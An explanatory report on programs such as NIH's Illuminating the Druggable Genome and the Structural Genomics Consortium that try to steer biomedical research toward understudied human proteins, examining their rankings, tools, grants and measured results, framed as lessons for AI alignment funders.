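# Funding programs that try to redirect research toward understudied genes and proteins, and what they suggest for AI alignment funders

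## Why funders try to redirect biological research

Biologists know a great deal about a small share of human genes and proteins and very little about most of the rest. Since about 2000, government agencies, charities and drug companies have tried to spread research more widely. They have paid for rankings of neglected proteins, free research materials, mice that each lack one gene, and grants for scientists willing to take up a protein that few others study. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems do not. Funders of alignment research might study these biology programs because they face a similar choice between identifying neglected topics, providing shared tools and awarding grants when an important problem attracts few researchers.

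### Genes, proteins and drug targets

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and about 20,000 human genes carry the instructions for making proteins. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up chemical reactions, passing signals and holding tissues together. A drug target is a protein whose activity a medicine changes to treat a disease. Many medicines are small molecules, which chemists can synthesise and which can often enter cells. An antibody is a much larger molecule, a protein that the immune system makes to bind one particular molecule. Researchers use antibodies to find and measure a protein in a sample.

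Researchers often study what a protein does by making a knockout, an animal or cell in which they have disabled the gene for that protein. The New York Times (2018) described a typical case. Scientists found a gene called C1orf106 in 2002, and in 2011 they linked variants of it to inflammatory bowel disease without knowing why. It took until 2018, 16 years after the gene's discovery, for a team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts to give a basic account of what the protein does. The team reported that mice unable to make the protein developed leaky guts, because it helps hold intestinal cells together.

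Researchers can also study a protein with a chemical probe, a small molecule potent and selective enough to test what that protein does in living cells. The probe blocks or alters the protein directly rather than changing the gene, which is closer to what a medicine would do.

Much of the case for intervening is that drugs might target many more proteins than they do now. Biologists call a protein druggable if it is known or predicted to bind a drug-like small molecule that changes its activity. *Program Snapshot*, a page from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Common Fund, cites an estimate of as many as 4,000 druggable human proteins, of which approved drugs target only 5 to 10 percent. People disagree about whether the rest include many good targets. Some may be understudied because they matter less or are harder to work on.

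### The 2011 diagnosis

Many biologists expected the human genome sequence, which appeared in draft around 2000, to broaden research, since it gave them a list of nearly every human protein. In 2011 the Toronto biochemist Aled Edwards and colleagues argued in *Nature*, in a comment with the title "Too many roads not taken", that this had not happened. BioWorld, a trade news service, reported their headline figure: more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still concerned the 10 percent that scientists knew before the genome was mapped. (A later review, *Hidden in plain sight*, gives the figure as 70 percent.)

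*The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), a longer companion paper by an overlapping group, gives the detail. The group took several families of related proteins, collected every name each protein had gone by, and counted the papers that a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, returned for each year. They call these counts "citations", although they are counts of papers. The method is rough because abbreviations such as "MR" pull in unrelated papers, so the group had experts check the rankings and exclude the worst cases.

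The picture was clearest for kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Humans have 518, and a full catalogue appeared in 2002. The 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84 percent of kinase papers up to that year, and the same 50 accounted for 77 percent from 2003 to 2008 and 74 percent in 2009. The 300 kinases with the fewest papers in 2002 accounted for 5 percent of the 2009 total. Attention shifted slowly, and the most visible exceptions (BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2) were kinases that geneticists had linked to human disease around 2003.

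More recent counts show little change. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers are distributed among proteins. The coefficient is 0 if every protein has the same number of papers and 1 if a single protein has them all. It was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that most genes have tens to low hundreds of papers, while a few have more than ten thousand.

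Edwards told Akst in *Q&A*, an interview for the magazine *The Scientist*, that scientists stay with their problems because they love them and like to go deeper into them. He put at least as much weight on the institutions scientists work in. A grant proposal needs context and preliminary results, and an obscure protein has neither. Reviewers of a paper on an unfamiliar protein tend to ask for more experiments, which take time that a student or an untenured professor does not have. Cheryl Arrowsmith, a structural biologist who works with Edwards, described a similar problem in *Targeting 20,000 proteins by 2035*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. She had served on a Canadian grant panel whose other members objected to an application because nobody worked on the protein in question. She was disappointed, but found the objection hard to argue with.

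The available tools also affect which proteins scientists study. A scientist who screens the whole genome may find dozens of promising proteins, but will tend to follow up those for which a good antibody or inhibitor is already on sale, and those are mostly the well-studied ones. In *Human genes*, a commentary on a large study by Stoeger and colleagues, Dunham (2018) called the general pattern the streetlight effect, meaning that people search where searching is easiest. Edwards thought that peer review and promotion would be slow to reform and that somebody could supply tools much sooner. He also saw that the market would not supply them, because a tool for a protein that no one studies has no customers.

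### The nuclear-receptor comparison

The belief that tools would redirect research came largely from one family of proteins, the nuclear receptors. These 48 proteins switch genes on or off when a hormone or another small molecule binds to them. Isserlin and colleagues thought they were close to an ideal test of this belief. Scientists had discovered about 30 of them at roughly the same time, in the mid-1990s, and regarded all of them as druggable and exciting but knew almost nothing about what they did. Drug companies then looked for compounds that would activate or block the receptors, and found them for some but not others.

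By 2009, each of the 19 receptors with the most papers had a high-quality chemical probe that anyone could buy, but only two of the other 29 did. Publishing a compound seemed to make little difference if it wasn't a usable probe. Several of the neglected receptors had published compounds, but these worked poorly in cells or were not on sale. Research attention to eight receptors had risen steeply since 1995, and a good commercial probe was the only shared feature the group could find.

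Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Popular receptors may have attracted probe-makers, rather than probes making receptors popular. The group argues that companies pursued all the receptors "without bias", so chemistry rather than popularity decided which ones got a probe. One of the group worked at GlaxoSmithKline and may have known the practice firsthand, but the paper doesn't report how much effort each receptor received. Even if the first searches were even-handed, turning a weak hit into a good probe takes years, and companies could have persisted longer with popular receptors, while suppliers stock what sells. Receptors that readily bind small molecules may also be easier to study in other ways.

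Isserlin and colleagues also found that the papers that introduced a probe are among the most cited for their receptor, and that all twelve of the most cited papers in the family either describe a probe or use one. These citations are weak evidence that probes attract research, because they show only that probes are useful, which would be true whether the probe or the interest in the receptor came first. Timing is better evidence. The group plotted each receptor's share of the family's papers by year, marked the dates of its cloning and its first probe, and reported that the share tended to rise when the probe came out. But growing interest in a receptor could have prompted both the probe and the papers. A funder could settle the matter by choosing at random which proteins receive a tool.

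The main comparison also slightly overstates the support for the hypothesis. The 19 leading receptors include those for estrogen, progesterone, androgen and glucocorticoids, which dominated the literature before 1995 and whose natural hormones scientists already knew. Comparing receptors that started the 1990s with similar amounts of research is a fairer test.

Few ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the cell membrane, had a selective compound in 2009, yet research still moved to the channels that geneticists had linked to disease. Biologists studied these with molecular methods that need only a copy of the gene. Among the nuclear receptors, too, a disease link or a striking effect in mice lacking the gene drew the first interest, before any probe existed. So at least two things can draw scientists to an obscure protein, a reason to care about it and a means of working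 on it. The group concluded that tools matter most in the long run. That may be right, but the conclusion relies heavily on the 48 nuclear receptors.

The gap among nuclear receptors has not closed. In *Comparative Evaluation and Profiling of Chemical Tools*, Lewandowski, Busch and colleagues (2025) tested the published compounds for one neglected branch of the family and found that most lacked the activity or selectivity to serve as tools.

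### The causal chain behind the programs

Edwards and his colleagues drew a practical conclusion from all this, which was to make tools for proteins that nobody yet cared about. Ten years later Müller, Ackloo and colleagues (2021), in *Target 2035*, still named the lack of tools as the main obstacle to understanding neglected proteins. Programs of this sort, whatever they pay for, rely on the same sequence of events:

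1. Someone identifies a neglected protein that is worth studying.
2. A tool or dataset lowers the cost of studying it.
3. Scientists who could use the tool or dataset notice it.
4. Some of them switch part of their work to the protein.
5. Results follow, and may bring in others.

The sequence can fail at any step, and early success does not make up for later failure. Funders have far more control over the first two steps than the rest. Müller and colleagues, describing an initiative then about a year old, listed awareness among scientists as a key challenge and were running monthly webinars to raise it. Getting scientists to switch is even harder. A free probe makes an experiment less expensive, but it does not change the grant panel that Arrowsmith described. Oprea, Bologa and colleagues (2018), in *Unexplored therapeutic opportunities in the human genome*, mapped neglected proteins for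 NIH and still expected scientists who choose drug targets to remain averse to risk.

### Four levers and a timeline

Funders have four main levers, which act on different steps of the sequence.

- **A map** shows which proteins are neglected and gathers what little is known about them. NIH's Target Development Levels, a four-way ranking of human proteins, are an example.
- **A reagent** is a material for experiments, such as a probe or an antibody. Programs in this field favour open reagents, which anyone may obtain and use without patent or contract restrictions.
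- **Systematic data** come from doing the same experiment on every member of a large set, for instance disabling each mouse gene in turn or solving protein structures one after another.
- **A grant** pays scientists directly to work on a neglected protein. It is the only lever that bears on the decision to switch without going through the cost of the experiment.

Most large programs combine several of these levers. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), the public–private partnership that Edwards directed, began by solving protein structures and moved on to probes. SGC (2026) dates its founding to 2003, but the ASBMB article gives 2004. NIH's program, Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG), has used all four levers and, according to Sharma's *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program* (2024), partnered with a separate NIH effort on knockout mice. New programs are still starting. ChEMBL's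 *Supporting LIGAND-AI's search for ligands for understudied targets* (2026) announced a five-year, 18-partner project led by SGC and the drug company Pfizer, and SGC's *Structural Genomics Consortium appoints global leadership team to scale Target 2035* (2026) described the second phase of a campaign to find a compound that modulates each human protein.

| Date | Event | Lever | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
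| 2003 | SGC begins work on protein structures | Systematic data | SGC |
| 2014 | NIH starts the three-year pilot of IDG | Map | NIH Common Fund |
| 2014 | GlaxoSmithKline shares 367 kinase inhibitors | Reagent | ASBMB |
| 2017 | IDG enters its second phase, with centers that make tools and a scheme of pilot grants | All four | NIH Common Fund |
| 2018 | Scientists announce a panel of about 90 probes from several companies | Reagent | ASBMB |
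| November 2020 | Target 2035 opens with a series of webinars | Reagent | Müller and colleagues |
| By 2021 | The European partnership EUbOPEN is developing open compound sets | Reagent | Müller and colleagues |
| September 2022 | IDG and the knockout-mouse program agree to develop mice for 27 ion channels | Systematic data | Sharma |
| January 2026 | LIGAND-AI begins | Reagent | ChEMBL |
| April 2026 | SGC expands its leadership for the second phase of Target 2035 | Reagent | SGC |

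### Tools delivered, attention moved, discoveries made

Programs tend to report how many tools they have delivered because that is easiest to count. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) lists more than 4,000 protein structures and more than 200 probes. Those totals don't measure whether anyone outside the consortium has used the structures or probes.

Attention moved is harder to measure. It means that scientists did more work on a protein than they would have done without the program, so the number of papers on that protein has to rise faster than the number on similar proteins that the program left alone. Papers by the program's own grantees need to be counted separately, since the funder paid for that work and would like to know whether other scientists also began studying the protein.

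The goal of these programs is discoveries, such as a new function for a protein, a link to a disease, or eventually a drug, and these are the last results to appear. Sharma reports that IDG's 98 pilot awards covered more than 120 understudied proteins and had led to more than 60 papers by early 2024. One line of work identified a role for the kinase RIOK3 in immunity to viruses. The awards look more successful when judged only by the number of proteins covered than when judged by new biology.

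In the data of Phan and colleagues, neglected proteins received more research in absolute terms between 2013 and 2022, but the Gini coefficient hardly changed. The median protein had accumulated the equivalent of 13.7 full papers by 2013 and 34.2 by 2022, about two and a half times as many, while the average roughly doubled, from 143 to 277. A protein's rank in 2013 had a correlation of 0.94 with its later gain in papers. These figures don't show that the programs failed, because IDG concentrated on three protein families and an index for all human proteins could easily miss gains concentrated there.

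The number of papers on a protein is also a poor measure of how much is known about it. Phan and colleagues compared paper counts with the amount of experimentally supported detail about each protein's function in the Gene Ontology, a shared database vocabulary, and found only a weak correlation. The database is an imperfect measure too. Recorded knowledge of PARK7, a protein with a role in Parkinson's disease, grew sixfold between 2013 and 2014. The group thinks this was probably because a British Parkinson's initiative paid for focused research and annotation at the same time. Some of the increase may have come from curators entering findings from older papers.

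## Ranking proteins by how little is known about them

A funder that wants to support work on neglected proteins first needs a list of them. The knowledge management center of NIH's IDG program made one by sorting every human protein into one of four Target Development Levels. Oprea and colleagues published the rules for this in 2018. They described choosing a drug target as allocating resources with incomplete information, and they wanted the levels to show how much and what kind of information exists on each protein.

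### The sorting rules

The levels run from Tclin (for "clinic") through Tchem ("chemistry") and Tbio ("biology") to Tdark. A protein goes into the first level whose test it passes:

1. Tclin: at least one approved drug produces its effect by acting on the protein.
2. Tchem: at least one small molecule acts on the protein at or below a set concentration. A lower concentration means a more potent molecule. The cut-off is 30 nanomolar (nM) for kinases, 100 nM for nuclear receptors and for G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs, a large family of receptors on the cell surface), 10 micromolar (10,000 nM) for ion channels, and 1 micromolar for all other proteins.
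3. Tbio: the protein has a confirmed link to an inherited disease in the OMIM catalogue, or an experiment has earned it one of the most specific terms in the Gene Ontology, or it passes two of three counts. The counts are a publication score above 5, three or more GeneRIFs, and 50 or more commercial antibodies.
4. Tdark: the protein passes none of these tests.

The publication score divides one point per paper among the proteins the paper mentions, so a paper that mentions only one protein adds a full point to that protein's score, and a paper that lists hundreds adds very little to each. A GeneRIF ("Gene Reference Into Function") is a short note in a US government database on what a paper found about a gene.

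Curators decide by hand which proteins meet the Tclin test, because a drug often binds proteins that have nothing to do with its effect. The cancer drug sunitinib inhibits 263 kinases, but the curators count only nine as the targets through which it works. Software applies the other tests, though experts have promoted a few proteins to Tchem themselves.

Oprea and colleagues set a Tchem potency cut-off for each protein family so that about 90 percent of the potency measurements for established drugs in that family would pass. This made the cut-off for ion channels more than 300 times looser than the one for kinases, and they thought it might need revising. The compound that qualifies an ion channel as Tchem may therefore be much weaker than one that qualifies a kinase. The test also doesn't require selectivity, so a molecule that hits dozens of kinases can qualify all of them as Tchem.

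Suppose the best known binder for some kinase works at 45 nM. That is too weak to meet the Tchem cut-off for kinases, so the kinase drops to the Tbio tests. Of the 194 kinases that reached those tests in 2018, 163 passed and were classed as Tbio, and the other 31 were Tdark. A GPCR with an equally potent binder would be Tchem. If a chemist improved the kinase's binder to 29 nM, the kinase would become Tchem too, although nobody would have learned anything new about what it does in the body.

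A hypothetical protein with four papers, three GeneRIFs, 50 antibodies in suppliers' catalogues, and no disease link or experimental annotation would be Tbio under the 2018 wording, because it has too few papers but enough GeneRIFs and antibodies. The University of New Mexico (UNM) Translational Informatics Division, which helps run the underlying database, words the rule differently. According to its *TCRD Home Page*, a protein without a potent enough compound or an experimental annotation is Tdark if it meets two of three conditions: a publication score below 5, three or fewer GeneRIFs, and 50 or fewer antibodies. The same protein meets all three, so it would be Tdark under this version.

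The two wordings differ only for proteins exactly on a cut-off. A more important difference is that an older page from Illuminating the Druggable Genome includes the OMIM test and the UNM page does not. Without that test, a protein with a confirmed inherited disease could be Tdark, which the 2018 rules did not allow. According to the *pharos400 readme* from NCATS, the NIH center that publishes the levels, the newest release keeps UNM's version of the counts and also omits OMIM from its listed criteria.

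### How many proteins are dark

The 2018 counts below come from Oprea and colleagues. The later counts come from the UNM page and describe the database as of late 2022.

| Level | 2018 | Share | Late 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tclin | 601 | 3% | 704 | 3% |
| Tchem | 1,402 | 7% | 1,971 | 10% |
| Tbio | 11,086 | 55% | 12,058 | 59% |
| Tdark | 7,031 | 35% | 5,679 | 28% |
| All proteins | 20,120 | 100% | 20,412 | 100% |

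*Pharos 2023* (Kelleher, Sheils and colleagues, 2022) puts Tdark at about 31 percent for the same version. That is the figure from the paper's previous edition, and it doesn't fit the counts.

The May 2026 release covers 20,654 proteins. NCATS reports that 2,137 proteins have moved to a higher level since the older release it uses for comparison. Of these, 1,320 went from Tbio to Tchem, 789 left Tdark, and only 28 became Tclin. The release notes don't include new totals for each level.

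### The database and its website

The evidence behind the levels is in the Target Central Resource Database (TCRD), which combined 55 data sets in 2018 and drew on 79 sources by 2022. These sources include data on drug activity, links to disease, the tissues in which each gene is active, and the effects of disabling the gene in mice. Each source has its own identifiers for proteins, diseases and compounds, so the database team has to match them before anyone can compare the records.

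Most scientists see the data through Pharos, a public website where they can filter human proteins by level, family or disease. Each protein has a page that shows which tests it passed and how close it came to passing the others. Sheils, Mathias and colleagues (2020) suggested in *TCRD and Pharos 2021* that showing the gaps might draw research to them. A guide on Pharos explains how a scientist can start from a familiar protein and find dark ones with a similar sequence or similar annotations. Another method is to list the proteins that interact with a dark protein and look for diseases they have in common.

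Scientists who pick a dark protein often don't know which tissue, disease or pathway to examine first. These searches address that difficulty, though Oprea and colleagues concede that no computer can yet identify the right starting point reliably. Pharos averaged about 3,300 users a month in 2022, which is respectable for a specialist database, but that figure doesn't show how many of them started studying a new protein.

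### Checks against grants, patents and searches

Oprea and colleagues also compared scientific interest across the levels by searching for protein names in patents and in R01 grants, NIH's standard awards for individual research projects. Tdark proteins appeared least often in both, and the counts rose through Tbio to Tchem. The difference between Tchem and Tclin was not statistically significant, perhaps because scientists already know a protein's biology well by the time it has a potent compound. NIH spent $32 billion on 42,924 R01 grants between 2011 and 2015, and 8,857 proteins had no link to any NIH funding in those years.

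The group also examined a year of visits to STRING, a database of interactions between proteins. Some visitors typed in the name of a gene, while others followed a link from another database. Visitors seldom typed in the names of dark proteins, which suggests that few scientists set out to look for them.

This agreement is good evidence that the levels track attention, but weaker evidence that they track understanding, because grants, patents and papers all tend to follow the same interests. The group also used the number of Gene Ontology annotations as an independent test, but this is partly circular because having an experimental annotation of that kind is one way a protein can qualify for Tbio. The comparison also can't show whether dark proteins lack funding because nobody is interested in them, or whether nobody is interested because they lack funding. Oprea and colleagues acknowledge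 this, though they suspect that the lack of good probes is the root cause.

### Why a protein can change level without a discovery

A protein can leave Tdark without anyone finding out what it does, so a shrinking Tdark is not necessarily a sign of success. Sheils et al. and Kelleher et al. both charted Tdark's decline from one version of the database to the next and called this an increase in "illumination".

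If the invented protein gained a fourth GeneRIF, it would still be Tdark under the current rule, because its publication score is below 5 and it has no more than 50 antibodies. If a supplier then listed a 51st antibody, the protein would become Tbio. The antibody would count even if nobody had used it or it didn't work. If a funder judged a program by how much Tdark shrank, the program could do well by commissioning antibodies for proteins just below the cut-off, which are easy to find in Pharos.

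The cut-offs are also fixed, while papers, GeneRIFs and antibodies accumulate. The kind of general growth in the literature that Phan and colleagues measured moves proteins out of Tdark even if each protein's share of attention stays the same. This growth would have happened without a program for neglected proteins.

A single large experiment can have a similar effect on Tchem. In *Moving targets in drug discovery*, Zdrazil, Richter and colleagues (2020) counted the proteins for which chemists published compound data each year. The count for kinases jumped to 306 in 2008 and 380 in 2011, and each peak came from one study that tested a set of inhibitors across the kinase family. A screen like that can put a kinase that nobody set out to study in Tchem by finding just one potent binder for it.

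A funder could partly correct for this background growth by comparing the proteins it supported with the rest. Excluding smell receptors, which the database treats separately, IDG's three families (GPCRs, kinases and ion channels) had 118 Tdark proteins in 2018 and 68 in the late-2022 version, a fall of 42 percent. Among all other proteins the fall was 19 percent. The difference is what IDG would hope for, but it rests on a net change of only 50 proteins, and the list of ion channels lost 11 entries over the same period. Drug companies have long favoured these families, so their Tdark counts might have fallen faster anyway. Their rate of change before the program began would be a useful comparison.

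Promotion to Tclin is much harder to achieve by accident, since it requires an approved drug, but it comes too late to guide a program. Oprea and colleagues list several proteins that were effectively dark two decades earlier and later became drug targets, and estimate that this transition takes 12 to 20 years. Researchers linked PCSK9 to disease in 2003, for example, and a cholesterol drug that acts on it reached the market in 2015. The group chose these cases because they succeeded, so the typical dark protein would presumably take longer, if it became a drug target at all.

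### Little known and important

The levels don't measure how much a protein matters. In 2018, 413 of the 421 olfactory receptors, which detect smells, were Tdark, and they made up about 6 percent of that level. A few are linked to metabolism and ageing, but a funder looking for drug targets would probably not start with them. But *Curation of causal interactions mediated by genes associated with autism* found 75 autism-linked proteins in Tdark, with hardly any experimental evidence to explain how they contribute to the condition.

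Oprea and colleagues also looked at 978 "landmark" genes, which other researchers had selected because their activity predicts much of the variation in other genes' activity. Only 8 percent of these were Tdark, compared with 35 percent of all proteins. The group took this as further support for a knowledge deficit. It could also mean that many dark proteins have less influence in the cells researchers usually test, since the landmark genes were chosen by measured activity rather than by how well known they were.

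Pharos has a tool that tries to combine the two qualities. For a given disease, it plots each protein's novelty (how scarce papers about it are) against its importance (how strongly it is associated with the disease). Both scores come from the literature, so a protein that hardly anyone has written about is unlikely to get a high importance score, however much it matters. Genetic studies that scan the whole genome are less prone to this problem because they can implicate a gene that nobody was looking for. Kelleher and colleagues added a ranking based on such studies, although it also gives weight to how often other papers cite them.

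### Other maps

The Unknome database, from Sean Munro's group at the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, gives each protein a numerical "knownness" score. It covers nearly two million proteins from humans and other species (Ware, *The ‘unknome’ catalogs nearly 2 million proteins. Many are mysterious*). Labroots (2023) reports that thousands of proteins score close to zero and that their number is falling only slowly.

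A numerical score is more useful than a level for choosing among dark proteins because it ranks them. A funder with money for 50 projects learns little from a list of 5,679 proteins with the same label. Including other species also helps. A protein that has changed little in both flies and humans probably does something useful, and biologists can study it quickly in flies, as Munro's group went on to do. Oprea, who was not involved in the project, told Ware that this could help researchers pick out important human proteins.

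Unlike a single score, the levels show what kind of knowledge exists about a protein. This matters because a funder would want to pay for biology if a protein has a potent compound but no known function, and for chemistry if its function is clear but no compound acts on the protein.

The Human Proteome Project, an international effort to catalogue human proteins, applies a stricter standard, requiring good evidence for at least one function. *The 2025 Report on the Human Proteome* (2026) places 5,562 of 19,435 proteins in its highest category of evidence, 288 more than a year earlier. Roughly 71 percent of human proteins were already outside Tdark by 2022, but about the same proportion still fall short of the project's standard. At 288 a year, it would take almost 50 years for all of them to meet it.

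## NIH's Illuminating the Druggable Genome program

Besides ranking proteins, IDG paid laboratories to make tools for neglected members of a few protein families and gave other scientists small grants to study them. The first awards came in 2014, and the program was closing by January 2024, when Sharma presented its results to an NIH council. The budget was $25.5 million for the pilot and $71 million for the implementation phase, a total of $96.5 million over about ten years. NIH had been spending about $6.4 billion a year on R01 grants, so IDG's yearly budget was about 0.15 percent of that. A program this small was unlikely to change how scientists divide their work among all 20,000 human proteins, but it could have noticeably increased research on a few hundred of them.

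### The pilot and the implementation phase

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2014) describes a pilot with one knowledge center and seven technology projects. The knowledge center built the database and Pharos. The technology groups tested whether existing laboratory methods would work on large numbers of unfamiliar proteins. Some disabled genes, singly or in pairs, and watched what happened to the cell or organism. Others screened compounds, or identified which proteins bind to one another using mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

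The pilot covered GPCRs, ion channels, kinases and nuclear receptors. NIH dropped the nuclear receptors before the second phase. It later explained that the other three families had enough understudied members to work on. The nuclear receptor family has only 48 members, so it may not have had enough.

The implementation phase began in 2017. The NIH Common Fund and the IDG Consortium describe these parts:

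| Part | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge management center | University of New Mexico and Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai | Maintain the database and Pharos |
| GPCR center | University of North Carolina (UNC) | Find and make small molecules that act on neglected receptors |
| Kinase center | UNC | Measure neglected kinases, map their partners and find inhibitors |
| Ion channel center | University of California, San Francisco | Study neglected channels, partly in mice |
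| Dissemination center | University of Miami and University of New Mexico | Get data and reagents to outside scientists |
| Informatics awards | Six teams, in two rounds | Predict what proteins do and improve Pharos |
| Pilot grants | 98 awards, from yearly calls | Produce first results on a neglected protein |

The three data and resource centers, one for each family, received much of the money. The UNC researchers who led the GPCR and kinase centers were awarded $28 million (Technology Networks, *Researchers Awarded $28M for Illuminating Druggable Genome NIH Grants*), about two-fifths of the phase's budget. NIH wanted the centers to use methods that handle many proteins at once instead of working gene by gene. The informatics awards were much smaller. For the second round, the NIH Common Fund planned to spend $1.4 million a year on two or three teams, partly to attract computer modellers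 who had never worked on these proteins.

NIH held back 10 percent of each center's funds for projects outside the center's original proposal, such as a collaboration with specialists in a particular disease. The consortium's policies required centers to put their data in public repositories. A center could ask to delay releasing up to a tenth of the data behind a paper by 180 days, to give trainees time to publish or lawyers time to settle patent questions. The dissemination center found suppliers and repositories for the reagents and was supposed to track who used the reagents.

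### Getting onto the list

In its first call for pilot grants, NIH named 328 eligible proteins: 125 kinases, 102 GPCRs and 101 ion channels. A protein qualified if it had few or no R01 grants and low scores on two automated counts of how often papers mention it. One of these counts, the publication score, also helps define Tdark. In the call, NIH described the scores only as "low" and gave no exact cutoffs.

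The R01 condition picked out proteins that the ordinary grant system had passed over. Oprea, Jan and colleagues, who led the IDG centers, called the need for prior knowledge to win a grant a "catch 22" in *Far away from the lamppost* (2018). To address this, NIH told reviewers of the pilot grants that applicants did not need preliminary data, and it encouraged applicants to use Pharos to justify their plans. Each grant paid up to $100,000 in direct costs (the research itself, before university overheads) for one year. The grants were not renewable because NIH expected grantees to use the results to apply for an R01.

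If the later calls kept the same limit, the 98 awards came to at most $9.8 million in direct costs, equal to about 14 percent of the implementation budget. IDG therefore spent far more on making tools and data than on paying scientists to change topic.

NIH's list was also much broader than Tdark. In the 2018 count, the three families had 118 Tdark proteins in total, so at least 210 of the 328 eligible proteins were better known than Tdark proteins. The kinase center worked from a longer list of 162 kinases and called all of them "dark", although *The Clinical Kinase Index* counts only 31 kinases in Tdark. Most of the center's dark kinases therefore had some recorded biology, and a few approved cancer drugs developed to target other kinases already inhibit several understudied ones at low concentrations.

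### The kinase center's work

A biologist who starts studying an unfamiliar kinase needs to know where it is active, which proteins it works with and what happens when it stops working. The center made tools to help answer each of these questions and published them on a website, which Berginski, Moret and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Dark Kinase Knowledgebase*.

Good antibodies are scarce for dark kinases, so the center looked for peptides (short protein fragments) that occur in only one kinase. A researcher cuts up the proteins in a sample and uses a mass spectrometer to look for the peptide. *Illuminating function of the understudied druggable kinome* (Gomez, Axtman and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of these peptides built from heavier atoms. After adding a known amount of the heavy peptide to the sample, the researcher can calculate how much of the kinase was there from the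 ratio of the ordinary peptide's signal to the heavy one's.

To find a kinase's partners, the center used two methods:

1. Attach a small tag to the kinase, pull it out of the cell by the tag, and identify whatever comes with it. This finds proteins that bind firmly.
2. Attach an enzyme called miniTurbo, which marks nearby proteins with the vitamin biotin, and then collect the marked proteins. This also catches partners that touch the kinase only briefly.

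By 2020 the center had published such maps for several kinases, and it planned to make one for all 162.

Inhibitors were harder. The center first tested each compound against a broad panel of kinases to see which ones it bound. Promising compounds went on to NanoBRET, a test in living cells, because a compound can bind a purified kinase well and still fail to reach it inside a cell. In this test, the kinase carries an enzyme that gives off light, and a fluorescent molecule in the kinase's binding site picks up the light and glows. A compound that binds the same site pushes the fluorescent molecule out, and the glow fades.

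The website listed tool compounds for about 30 kinases in 2020. By 2025 the total was 44 of the 162, or 27 percent, according to *Identifying and evaluating understudied protein kinases using biological and chemical criteria* (Koch and Bajorath, 2025). Koch and Bajorath describe the 44 as having high-quality chemical probes. They require a probe to be at least 30 times more potent against its target than against related proteins, and to come with a similar but inactive molecule to use as a control. They also cite a 2023 search that found qualifying probes for only 25 percent of all human kinases. The center may have used a looser standard, since it would be surprising if kinases selected partly for their lack of tools had overtaken the family as a whole. The center's publications describe some compounds as "narrow spectrum" inhibitors or as starting points for a probe, although these may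 not be among the 44.

Koch and Bajorath report that 35 of the 162 kinases on IDG's list count as chemically explored, and that for 15 of these, chemists have published at least 100 inhibitors with reliable data. About half of the 119 kinases with the least chemistry were not on the list. This doesn't make the list wrong, because an inhibitor that also hits 20 other kinases is no use for finding out what one of them does, and some of the chemistry may be more recent than the list. But a funder who wanted to fill gaps in chemistry would have chosen quite different kinases.

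The website has a page for each kinase that combines the center's results with data from elsewhere. Scientists often asked the center where in the body a kinase is active, so the team built a browser that ranks kinases by their activity in each organ. Dark kinases ranked relatively high in the brain regions. That could help a neuroscientist choose one to study, and it may partly explain why they have been neglected, since most kinase drugs are for cancer.

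### Outputs and discoveries

The NIH Common Fund reports that IDG produced small molecules, assays, mice, modified cell lines, data sets and other resources for more than 100 understudied proteins across the three families. Sharma similarly describes a better understanding of nearly 100 proteins. The Common Fund's total is less than a third of the 328 proteins on the eligible list. A protein with only a new cell line counts the same as one with a selective probe, so the total measures how widely the program spread its work.

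The discovery that follows most directly from the center's methods is that CK1γ3, a member of the casein kinase 1 gamma family, has a distinct role in WNT signalling, a system that guides how cells grow and that often goes wrong in cancer. The kinase team found this by mapping the proteins near each member of the family, and reported it in a 2022 paper included in the IDG Consortium's *Illuminating Function of the Understudied Druggable Kinome*. In another paper, the center's chemists and their collaborators used an inhibitor they had made to show that the kinase CDKL5 affects how cells work in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

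RIOK3 has gone furthest toward a treatment. After linking it to antiviral immunity with their pilot grant, the researchers joined the company Dermaxon on a small-business award to develop it as a drug target for a form of lupus that affects the skin. They now have potent molecules that bind RIOK3, including some that make the cell destroy it, and they found that blocking RIOK3 stops inflammation from spreading to neighbouring cells. Other pilot grantees have won larger awards, and Sharma mentions R01 projects on the kinase BCKDK in cognition and the NEK family of kinases in cancer. These are selected successes, so the share of all 98 awards that led to an R01 would be more informative.

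It is hard to say how much of the published work IDG caused. Large laboratories routinely credit several grants on one paper, and the kinase center's publication list includes papers on cereblon and deubiquitinating enzymes, which are not kinases. In the University of Eastern Finland's *Kinase target watch article series highlights therapeutic opportunities*, Asquith, who contributed to a series of short articles on neglected kinases, observes that several of them are now in clinical development, but companies may well have chosen them for reasons unrelated to IDG.

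*Dark kinase annotation, mining, and visualization using the Protein Kinase Ontology* describes a database with entries for 153 dark kinases, only 45 of which had any information on their pathways. Koch and Bajorath conclude that the kinase effort has mostly advanced assays, and that drug developers have still not explored these kinases much. They attribute this partly to companies choosing targets based on evidence about disease. A company that has a good inhibitor but no disease to treat with it has little reason to continue.

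### The choice of families

The 118 Tdark proteins in the three families were 52 GPCRs (not counting smell receptors), 35 ion channels and 31 kinases. They made up only 1.7 percent of the 7,031 proteins in Tdark in 2018.

NIH chose the three families because they had enough understudied members, laboratories could adapt existing methods to study them in bulk, and chemists had shown many times that proteins of these kinds make good drug targets. NIH's *Illuminating understudied druggable proteins using pan-cancer proteogenomics data* reports that 41 percent of approved drugs act on the three families. Linking a neglected kinase to a disease is therefore more useful than linking a protein that no small molecule is likely to bind, because a chemist can start work at once.

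The argument about methods is also strong. Kinases have similar binding sites, so one panel of tests works for hundreds of them, and Müller and colleagues call this family-by-family approach efficient and practical. But because the sites are similar, a compound that fits one kinase tends to fit others, which is a large part of why selective probes are so scarce.

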